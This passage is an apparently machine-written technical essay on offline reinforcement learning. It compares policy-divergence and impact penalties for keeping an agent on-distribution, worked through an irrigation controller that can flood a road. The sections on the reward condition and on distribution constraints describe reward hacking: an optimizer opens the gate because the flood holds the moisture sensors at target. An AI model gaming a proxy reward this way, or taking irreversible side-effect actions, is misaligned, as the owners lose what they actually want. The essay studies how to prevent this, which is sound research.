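# Keeping a reinforcement learner on-distribution: policy-divergence penalties and impact penalties compared

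## What a robustness guarantee assumes about where the agent goes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Theory can guarantee, for example, that a learned strategy will earn at least a certain amount, or that it will fall short of the best strategy by no more than a certain margin. Every such guarantee holds in the region where the agent's data, its model of the environment, or its allowance for error in that model is valid, and it can fail when the agent's own actions take it outside that region. An agent that stays inside the region is *on-distribution*.

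Researchers have proposed two kinds of penalty that might keep an agent on-distribution. A policy-divergence penalty reduces the agent's reward when it chooses actions with probabilities that differ from those of a reference strategy. An impact penalty reduces the reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. To judge either penalty, we first need to know exactly what the guarantees assume.

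### The decision process and an irrigation controller

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

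A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$V_\pi(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t = r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

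The running example is a controller that irrigates a field over an episode of 100 steps. At each step it reads the soil moisture and adjusts a valve, and its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how close the moisture sensors are to a target. The controller can also open a sluice gate, which floods a nearby road that the controller cannot drain afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9, so a step beyond the hundredth would have a weight of about 0.00003, and the infinite sum above approximates the episode well enough.

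The controller learns from a log that human operators recorded at many similar farms, not by experimenting on the field. The policy that produced the data is called the *behavior policy*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that people accept this restriction when patients or customers are part of the environment, because no accurate simulator exists and an algorithm that experiments can do real harm. If the operators moved the valve constantly but opened the gate, on average, once in 10,000 steps, about one logged episode in a hundred would contain a flood.

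The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the measure sum to one. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out, the return is then just the average reward over the occupancy measure (times $1/(1-\gamma)$, if the return is not normalized in the same way). The operators' occupancy of flooded states is about 0.0009. A policy that opens the gate on the first step has an occupancy of 0.9 there.

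The *support* of a distribution is the set of states and actions that have positive probability under it. Flooded states are in the support of the operators' data, but their probability is very low.

### Three ways to measure a difference in behavior

Penalties and guarantees both use a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $q$ be the reference distribution and $p$ the new one. A penalty measures distance from a reference policy, which may be the behavior policy, an imitation of it, or the previous policy in training. Here it is the operators' policy. Suppose the new controller opens the gate with probability 0.01 at each step. The table compares the two policies at a single step, first for operators who open the gate with probability 0.0001 and then for operators who never open it.

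| Measure | Formula | Reference opens gate at 0.0001 | Reference never opens gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum \lvert p-q \rvert$ | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | $\sum p \ln (p/q)$ | 0.036 | infinite |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum (p-q)^2/q$ | 0.98 | infinite |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the L1 distance, which runs from 0 to 2. If a rare action becomes a hundred times more common but is still rare, total variation changes little. KL divergence depends on the ratio $p/q$, and chi-squared divergence depends on it more steeply, so both are much more sensitive to the same change. Both are infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference, while total variation changes little if that probability is small.

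### Model error counts where the policy goes

An agent that learns from a log does not know the true kernel $P$. It estimates a kernel $\hat P$ and computes returns from that. The *simulation lemma* bounds how wrong those returns can be. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a version that weights the error at each state-action pair by the policy's occupancy. In terms of the normalized occupancy above, and with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it is

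$$\left|V_\pi(P) - V_\pi(\hat P)\right| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\left[\left\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\right\|_1\right].$$

To prove the bound, we write the policy's value under each kernel as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then subtract one from the other. The rewards cancel, leaving a one-step error from predicting the next state with $\hat P$ instead of $P$, plus the discounted gap at the next state. Repeating the subtraction along a trajectory in the true environment turns the gap into a discounted sum of one-step errors, which is an average over the occupancy measure. Each one-step error is at most half the L1 distance times the largest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the bound its second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

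A model error at a state-action pair that the policy never reaches adds nothing to the bound. Suppose the controller's model is exact while the road is dry, including the fact that an open gate causes a flood, but completely wrong about how a flooded field behaves (an L1 distance of 2). With this model, the bound is about 0.08 out of 10 for the operators' own policy and 81 for the policy that opens the gate on the first step. The second bound exceeds the maximum of 10, so it guarantees nothing. Dann and colleagues make the related point that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly.

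The bound weights the model's errors by the policy's occupancy in the true environment, which the agent does not know. Swapping the two kernels in the proof gives an equally valid bound weighted by the policy's occupancy in the model. A planner can compute those weights, but it still cannot compute the errors they multiply.

Now take an L1 error of 0.1 at every state-action pair, which means that the model misplaces 5% of the probability at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards in $[0,1]$ the lemma gives

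$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2 \times (1-0.9)^2} = 4.5.$$

An error that looks minor at each step can put the return off by up to 4.5 out of 10.

That figure is somewhat pessimistic. The usual proof allows the model to misplace a fresh 5% at every step, without subtracting the probability that has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked how much the two state distributions still overlap after each step. For a known reward and an L1 error of $\epsilon$ they obtained

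$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)},$$

which is about 3.1 here. They also showed that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing a case that reaches it. Under one kernel the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. Under the other it slips, with probability 0.05 per step, into a state with reward 0 from which there is no return. This is close to the irrigation example: a controller whose model leaves out a 5% risk of permanent ruin expects a return of 10 and gets 6.9. The difference between the bounds grows with the horizon. At a discount factor of 0.99 the original lemma gives 495 out of a possible 100, and the tight bound gives 83. That is better mathematics but not much comfort.

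Most models are trained by maximum likelihood, which minimizes KL divergence, but the lemma is stated in terms of total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. An average KL divergence of 0.005 therefore keeps the average L1 error at or below 0.1, but halving the bound on the return requires cutting KL to a quarter.

### Planning for the worst kernel

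Instead of bounding the error afterwards, a robust method plans for it. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual set-up. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ of environments, each with its own kernel and reward function, and scores a policy by its worst case:

$$V_\pi^{\mathcal U} = \min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U} V_\pi(P,r).$$

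The robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case value over a set of possible environments. It solves a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent, "nature", then chooses an environment from the set. The game is intractable in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the others.

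Lobel and Parr's two-state case shows how this relates to the simulation lemma. Suppose the estimated kernel always stays in the rewarding state, the rewards are known, and $\mathcal U$ contains every kernel within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the estimate. The worst kernel in $\mathcal U$ leaves that state with probability 0.05 at each step, so the robust value is 6.9. A robust planner would have predicted this value from the start, whereas an ordinary planner predicted 10.

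*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states that a robust-optimal policy earns at least the robust value under every kernel in the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) requires the true kernel to lie within a known distance of the estimate at each state-action pair, which makes the robust value a lower bound on the true one. The designer has to supply that distance. If it is too small, the true kernel may fall outside the set. If it is 2, the set contains every possible kernel, and the guarantee holds but is almost useless for predicting what the controller will earn.

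### Coverage, model and reward

Each guarantee in this literature assumes some combination of three conditions. These conditions can fail separately, and the irrigation controller can violate each of them.

The *coverage condition* requires the policy to visit only states and actions that the data describe well. Jiang and Xie begin with the simplest way to evaluate a new policy from old data, which is to reweight each logged episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the behavior policy that collected the data. This works only if the behavior policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. The weights can also grow exponentially with episode length. If the new policy makes actions up to $C$ times as likely as the behavior policy did, an episode's weight can reach $C^H$ after $H$ steps, which is about 14,000 for $C = 1.1$ and 100 steps.

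Methods that use the Markov property need less, because they can pool all visits to the same state, whatever the path that led there. For them the relevant number is a coverage coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines as the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}.$$

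If the model distinguishes only a dry road from a flooded one, and the data follow the operators' occupancy, then opening the gate on the first step gives a coefficient of about 1,000. The effect of a large coefficient depends on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the number of samples sufficient to learn a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behavior policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behavior policy and cannot improve it, and that poor coverage can make a guarantee meaningless however simple the underlying problem is.

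Coverage also introduces distance from the behavior policy into the mathematics. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma that measures model error only on the logged data, so it needs an extra term for the divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

The *model condition* requires the true kernel to lie in the uncertainty set. It can fail even when coverage is perfect. Suppose that after the log ends, the water company rebuilds a weir upstream, and an open valve now delivers twice as much water. The controller keeps to states and valve settings that appear thousands of times in the log, and never touches the gate. But the true kernel is now outside the set, so the worst case over the set is no longer guaranteed to bound the controller's performance. The controller itself can also cause this failure in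 environments that react to its policy, such as roads whose congestion changes with a routing system.

If the model condition fails, a check of coverage can also be wrong. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if two transition kernels differ by at most $\epsilon$ in L1 distance everywhere, the occupancy measures of any one policy under them differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.9, and the largest possible difference is 2. An agent that uses its model to predict where a policy will go may check whether the data cover the wrong places.

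The *reward condition* requires the reward being optimized to track the intended one in whatever states the policy visits. The controller's reward comes from moisture sensors, but its owners want a healthy crop and a usable road. The measured and intended rewards agree closely in the log because the road is almost always dry. Suppose the flood holds the sensors at their target, so that from then on the measured reward is 1 at every step while the intended reward is 0. If the two rewards agree whenever the road is dry, they differ by an average of 0.0009 per step under the operators' policy. Under the policy that opens the gate at once, the difference is 0.9 per step, or 9 points of return out of 10.

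Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward by this pattern. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, but it can be arbitrarily wrong where that policy seldom goes. Their traffic example has the same structure as the flood. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes given the way people normally drive. In that simulator and three other realistic settings, optimizing the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward below what the base policy had earned. They call this outcome *reward hacking*, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold. More data on how water moves would not have helped the irrigation controller, since a perfect simulator, with unlimited coverage and an exact kernel, would let it find the flood sooner.

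### One flood, two descriptions

The weir and the gate seem to break different conditions, because one changes the kernel and the other takes the controller to unfamiliar states. But this difference depends partly on how the designer wrote down the problem.

Suppose the state includes a variable for whether the road is flooded. Opening the gate then moves the controller from a dry state to a flooded one. The kernel doesn't change, since it always contained probabilities for flooded states. But coverage fails, because the log has little data on flooded states.

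Now suppose the designer left the road out, and the state records only soil moisture. Before the flood, a moist field with the valve closed dries out by the next step with probability 0.3. After the flood that probability is 0. The state is the same and so is the action, but the next-state probabilities have moved by an L1 distance of 0.6. In this description the controller is somewhere entirely familiar, and it is the kernel that has changed. A kernel estimated from the log would be almost exactly the dry-road one, and an uncertainty set of radius 0.1 around it would not contain the new one. What fails now is the model condition. (Strictly speaking the process is no longer Markov, because the next moisture level depends on whether the gate opened at some earlier step.)

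Both descriptions are valid. Any practical state leaves out most of the world, and a designer could often turn an apparent change of kernel into a change of state by adding a variable, such as the height of the weir. The literature on environments that react to the policy mostly describes a change of kernel. Mandal, for example, writes the kernel as $P_\pi$, a function of the deployed policy. So "the agent went somewhere new" and "the agent changed its environment" can describe the same event, and we cannot assign the first problem to policy-divergence penalties and the second to impact penalties.

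The flood raises both penalties. The policy-divergence penalty rises because the operators almost never opened the gate, and the impact penalty rises because the road would have stayed dry under the baseline. If the state omits the road, a penalty on action probabilities still registers the gate opening, because that is one of the controller's actions, but an impact penalty computed from soil moisture alone registers only that the field is wetter than it would otherwise have been.

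## The case for staying close to the policy behind the data

A log records what happened after each action in it. If a new policy keeps to logged actions in logged states, the agent can work out the policy's consequences from the log. Otherwise, it has to extrapolate.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved a sharp version of this for finite environments in which every action has only one possible outcome. A log is enough to evaluate a policy exactly, for every possible reward function, if and only if every state-action pair the policy visits appears in the log at least once. If the log consists of whole episodes, a learner that considers only logged actions also converges to the best policy that stays within the logged pairs, and this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any logged state. When outcomes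 are random, the agent also needs the right probabilities, and learning them exactly may take unlimited data.

A policy-divergence penalty is a soft version of the same restriction. It is easy to compute because it requires only the action probabilities of two policies. The irrigation controller would need no model of the river, no list of things its owners care about, and no estimate of what would have happened if it had done nothing.

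### From small policy changes to guaranteed improvement

The trust-region argument puts a number on how far a policy can move before the old data stop being a good guide to it. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ the return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the *performance difference lemma*, which gives the exact gain from switching to a new policy $\pi'$:

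$$V_{\pi'} - V_\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\pi'}}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

The proof uses the fact that the advantage at step $t$ equals, on average, $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. If we take the discounted sum of these terms along an episode of $\pi'$, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-V_\pi(s_0)$, and the rewards add up to the return of $\pi'$.

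The difficulty is that the average runs over $\mu_{\pi'}$, the occupancy of a policy that nobody has deployed yet, while the data come from $\pi$. The obvious substitute is to keep the new policy's actions but use the old policy's states:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = V_\pi + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi,\ a\sim\pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

This surrogate is exact for an infinitesimal change of policy but can be badly wrong for a large one. For example, a new controller that opens the gate on the first step would spend 90% of its discounted time in a flood, but the surrogate averages over states that are dry 99.91% of the time.

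Kakade and Langford's remedy was *conservative policy iteration*. Instead of jumping to an apparently better policy $\pi'$, the agent mixes a little of it into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi'.$$

At each step the agent follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$, so it gets through the first $t$ steps without a single departure with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$. Until the first departure, its states have exactly the old distribution. Bounding what can go wrong afterwards gives, in a slightly simplified form,

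$$V_{\pi_{\text{new}}} \ge L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any state. The guaranteed steps are tiny. Suppose we scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and $\pi'$ has an average advantage of 0.1. Kakade and Langford then recommend $\alpha = 0.0025$, which guarantees an improvement of 0.00125.

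Mixtures are awkward to maintain when the policy is a neural network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any two policies by letting $\alpha$ be the largest total variation between them in any state:

$$V_{\pi'} \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha^2, \qquad \epsilon = \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|.$$

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers. If the total variation distance between them is at most $\alpha$, we can make them pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement, since both policies are in the same state until then. It goes wrong only if one disagreement takes the agent to a different state and the surrogate then evaluates a second disagreement in the wrong state. This is why the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$.

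Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so that the policies disagree on at most one action in a hundred. The penalty is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99 \times 0.01^2}{0.01^2} = 3.96.$$

The surrogate gain has to exceed 3.96 before the true return is sure to rise, and it can't. The average advantage of the new policy in any state is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$, so the largest possible surrogate gain is $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 2$. At this discount factor the bound can certify an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.005. (A line earlier in the proof has a tighter penalty, with $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ in place of one factor of $1-\gamma$. It comes to 1.99, which leaves room for a guaranteed gain of about 0.01.)

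Squared total variation is at most the KL divergence, so the same guarantee holds if the penalty is the largest KL divergence in any state multiplied by $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 39,600 here. A coefficient that large would make learning extremely slow. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore maximizes the surrogate while limiting the average KL divergence over visited states, because limiting it in every state is impractical. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations depart from the theory, though TRPO still tended to improve steadily in their experiments.

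According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacks a version that keeps its step-by-step guarantee when a function approximator, such as a neural network, estimates the values. The underlying idea still holds, however. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values are a good guide to another's performance when the two visit similar states. Policies that are similar enough do visit similar states, although small differences in action can add up over a long episode.

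### A trust region moves with the policy

TRPO measures each new policy's distance from the one just before it, so the constraint limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it changes in total. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per update, a controller could go from opening the gate once in 10,000 steps to opening it at every step within 100 updates, without ever leaving its trust region. If a flooded field holds the sensors at their target, the measured return could rise with each update.

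An agent that learns by acting can move its reference policy with each update, because it collects fresh data with each new policy and its advantage estimates always describe the states it now visits. An agent that learns from a log gets no fresh data, so its reference has to stay where the data are, at the behavior policy or an imitation of it. Fujimoto and colleagues describe their method as an off-policy variant of the trust region that keeps the policy close to any combination of the policies that collected the data.

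A fixed reference gives a different kind of guarantee. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the learned policy can fall below the behavior policy, on an objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The possible loss is proportional to the total variation between the two policies, averaged over states that the behavior policy visits. One part of the loss has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the other has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and comes from the mismatch between the states that the two policies visit. Under TRPO's theorem, each policy is no worse than the last. This bound instead compares the final policy with the operators, which is the comparison the owner of an irrigation system would want.

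### Why value estimates blow up outside the log

Q-learning, the basis of most offline methods, estimates an action's value as the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum covers every action, including those nobody has taken in that state, for which a neural network still outputs a value. If the network overestimates one of these values enough to make it the maximum, the error enters the value of the preceding action, then of the one before that.

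Suppose every logged action in the irrigation log earns 0.8 per step and has a true value of 8, but in every state the network wrongly values one unlogged valve setting at 0.5 more than the logged actions. The estimated values of the logged actions then converge to the solution of $Q = 0.8 + 0.9(Q + 0.5)$, which is 12.5, although no policy can earn more than 10. If the network instead values the setting at 12% more than the logged actions, each round of learning multiplies their estimated value by $0.9 \times 1.12 = 1.008$ and adds 0.8, so the estimates grow without limit.

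An agent that could act would try the overrated setting, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't run that test. Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this matters by training two agents side by side on a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions. The agent that didn't choose them did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. When trained on an expert's log, the offline agent soon learned to prefer actions that the expert never took, and failed.

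More data does not necessarily help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent's value estimates were enormous but its actual returns were negative, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. We should expect this if the errors are in the value estimates for actions the expert never takes, because a longer log of the same expert would not include those actions either.

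### How offline methods stay near the log

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ, which first trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each state the model generates several candidate actions, a second network adjusts each one within a small range, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. BCQ is plain imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and a wide range. In tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy on every task, although plain imitation did better when the data came from an expert.

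BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, is designed to let the learned policy choose freely among actions that the behavior policy takes with more than some threshold probability. The behavior policy is unknown, so BEAR approximates this constraint by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy between the two policies, a distance that can be estimated from samples alone.

Other methods penalize distance from the policy behind the data more directly. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. BRAC adds a divergence penalty, such as KL, to both the value estimates and the policy update. TD3+BC just adds an imitation loss to an existing algorithm, TD3.

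Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works on the values instead of the policy. During training it pushes down the estimated values of actions that the current policy favors, and pushes up those of logged actions. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, write out the effect of one round. From the usual target, CQL subtracts

$$\lambda\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right],$$

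where $\beta$ is the behavior policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the operators open the gate with probability 0.0001 and the controller with probability 0.01, the estimated value of opening it drops by $99\lambda$. Averaged over the controller's own actions, the deduction is exactly $\lambda$ times the chi-squared divergence, which is $0.98\lambda$ here. So CQL is a policy-divergence penalty too, even though it never constrains the policy directly.

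Most of these methods need an estimate of the behavior policy, and a bad estimate weakens the constraint. Han and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it on nine robot datasets. On two of them, the more flexible estimator gave too much probability to actions well outside the data, and performance dropped.

### Matching the distribution or staying in its support

These methods define closeness differently. A distribution constraint requires the new policy's action probabilities to resemble the operators', while a support constraint allows any action the operators took reasonably often, at any probability.

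The argument for support constraints starts from data that are varied but bad. If the operators had moved the valve at random, the log would cover every setting well, and a good policy could be learned from it. A distribution constraint would still force the controller to act almost at random. Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the eventual gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible one:

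$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,b(\Pi).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of allowed policies, $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the states they reach can lie from the data, $\bar\delta$ is the average error of one round of value learning on the logged states, and $b(\Pi)$ is the one-step loss from ruling out better policies. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\bar\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.9\,C(\Pi) + 10\,b(\Pi)$. Widening $\Pi$ so that $C(\Pi)$ rises from 1 to 5 adds 3.6 to the first term, so it lowers the bound only if it also reduces $b(\Pi)$ by more than 0.36.

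BEAR controls this trade-off through its threshold, and the choice can matter enormously. Kumar and colleagues prove that $C$ is at most a certain multiple of its value for the behavior policy alone. The multiple is

$$1 + \frac{\gamma(1-\kappa)}{(1-\gamma)f},$$

where $\kappa$ is the threshold and $f$ is the data's smallest frequency for any state that the allowed actions can reach. If the irrigation model distinguishes only a dry road from a flooded one, a threshold of 0.001 rules out the gate, and the multiple is about 10. A threshold of 0.00005 lets the gate in. Then $f$ drops to 0.0009 and the multiple is about 10,000.

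Singh and colleagues add a case where no single strength of distribution constraint works. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. A learner should copy the drivers closely at the light and choose selectively when merging. In a maze with the same structure, the recorded actions were consistent in the narrow corridors and close to random in the wide rooms. CQL wandered in the rooms when the constraint was strong and hit the corridor walls when it was weak. A version of CQL that reweighted the data to approximate a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time.

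Gao and colleagues built a grid in which the behavior policy became less and less likely to take the right action as it approached the goal. BRAC's learned policy deteriorated in the same way. SPOT, which is meant to enforce a support constraint by penalizing actions with a low probability under the behavior policy, did well while the right action was fairly common in the data but also deteriorated when it became rare. Gao and colleagues' alternative applies one fixed penalty to actions outside the support and none to those inside. Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that divergences restrict the shape of the policy where this isn't needed and don't strictly keep it inside the support.

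All of this assumes that the estimated values are worth maximizing once coverage is good. The flood is a case where they aren't. Han and colleagues place imitation, KL penalties and support constraints on a single scale, with policies of the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)^{w}\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

An exponent of $w = 0$ gives a support constraint, $w = 1$ a KL penalty, and a large $w$ something close to imitation. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy follows the values. Suppose the controller can either open the gate, with an estimated value of 10 because the flood holds the sensors at their target, or stay with ordinary valve settings, worth 8. With $\tau = 0.5$, the controller opens the gate with these probabilities at each step:

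| Constraint | Exponent $w$ | Probability of opening the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0 | 0.98 |
| KL penalty | 1 | 0.005 |
| Closer to imitation | 2 | 0.0000005 |

The operators sometimes opened the gate, so that action is in the support of the data, and the log correctly shows what happens to the sensors afterwards. The reward, however, is wrong. A distribution constraint gives some protection here because it discourages actions that are rare in the log. (A KL penalty is also equivalent to robustness against certain changes in the reward.) The protection is partial, though, because a 0.005 chance of a flood per step gives about a 40% chance of at least one flood in 100 steps. Support constraints make better use of a log, but the designer has to trust the reward more.

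### Benchmark scores

Han and colleagues compared their method, ACPO, which adjusts the exponent $w$ automatically during training, with earlier methods on two collections of offline tasks. D4RL, the standard collection, contains simulated robots that walk or run, mazes (AntMaze) and a kitchen. The newer NeoRL2 covers industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with time delays and small datasets. In D4RL, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives average scores per dataset, with a dash where they reported no score for a method.

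| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Kitchen (2) | NeoRL2 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 66.9 | 23.8 | 14.8 | – |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 56.7 |
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 | 0.0 | – |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 73.2 |

SPOT beats the three older methods on locomotion and AntMaze but scores zero on the kitchen tasks, so relaxing the constraint doesn't always help. Gao and colleagues report larger gains from relaxing it further. On a medium-quality dataset for the hopping robot, their method scored 100.9, against 86.0 for SPOT and 59.3 for TD3+BC. Both papers report the same SPOT and TD3+BC scores for that dataset, so the two comparisons are not independent, and each paper reports good results for its own method. Singh and colleagues point out that D4RL data mostly lack the uneven variability that hurts distribution constraints, which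 may be why those constraints have looked good there.

The NeoRL2 results are the best evidence here for staying close to the policy behind the data. The logged data average 60.9. Of the eight methods in Han and colleagues' comparison, only plain imitation (62.1), TD3+BC and ACPO did better overall, and all three explicitly keep the policy close to the logged actions. RAMBO, which plans with a learned model, averaged −38, mostly because it scored −422 on one task. When data are scarce and the environment is awkward, it seems hard to improve on the policy that produced the data, and a method that tries can easily do much worse.

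Closeness alone doesn't make a policy safe if the log contains unsafe behavior. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty on distance from the behavior policy and adds a second learned value, which estimates whether the agent can still avoid violating a safety constraint. The method met the cost limits on every task in the evaluation, but it needs data with labeled costs, and the irrigation log has no such labels for the road.

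### Separating model error from policy shift

A controller can also learn a model from the log and plan with that. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), derived a relative of the simulation lemma for this case, with separate quantities for model error on the data and for policy shift:

$$V_\pi(P) \ge V_\pi(\hat P) - \left[\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4R_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

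The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the expected total variation distance between predicted and true outcomes under the data-collecting policy, at the time step where it is largest. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The policy shift counts twice because the proof compares the new policy with the data-collecting policy twice: first with both in the real environment, then with the data-collecting policy in the real environment and the new policy in the model.

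With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1, $\epsilon_m = 0.005$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$, model error contributes 0.9 to the bound and policy shift contributes 4.0, out of a maximum return of 10. More data from the operators could shrink the 0.9, but only a policy closer to theirs can shrink the 4.0. The bound therefore supports a policy-divergence penalty even when the designer has a good model.

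The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the model may be useless as soon as the policies disagree. Janner and colleagues measured how fast model error grew in practice as a policy moved away from the data, and found that it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. MBPO relies on this finding and runs only short simulations, each starting from a state in the real data.

Alles and colleagues applied the same idea to offline learning. Their method models states and actions jointly and keeps the policy within the support of the modeled actions, instead of subtracting a penalty where the model seems uncertain, as many model-based methods do. On D4RL, it roughly matched or beat two methods with uncertainty penalties on all but three datasets, and it made progress in the mazes, where both of the others failed.

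### Quantilizers

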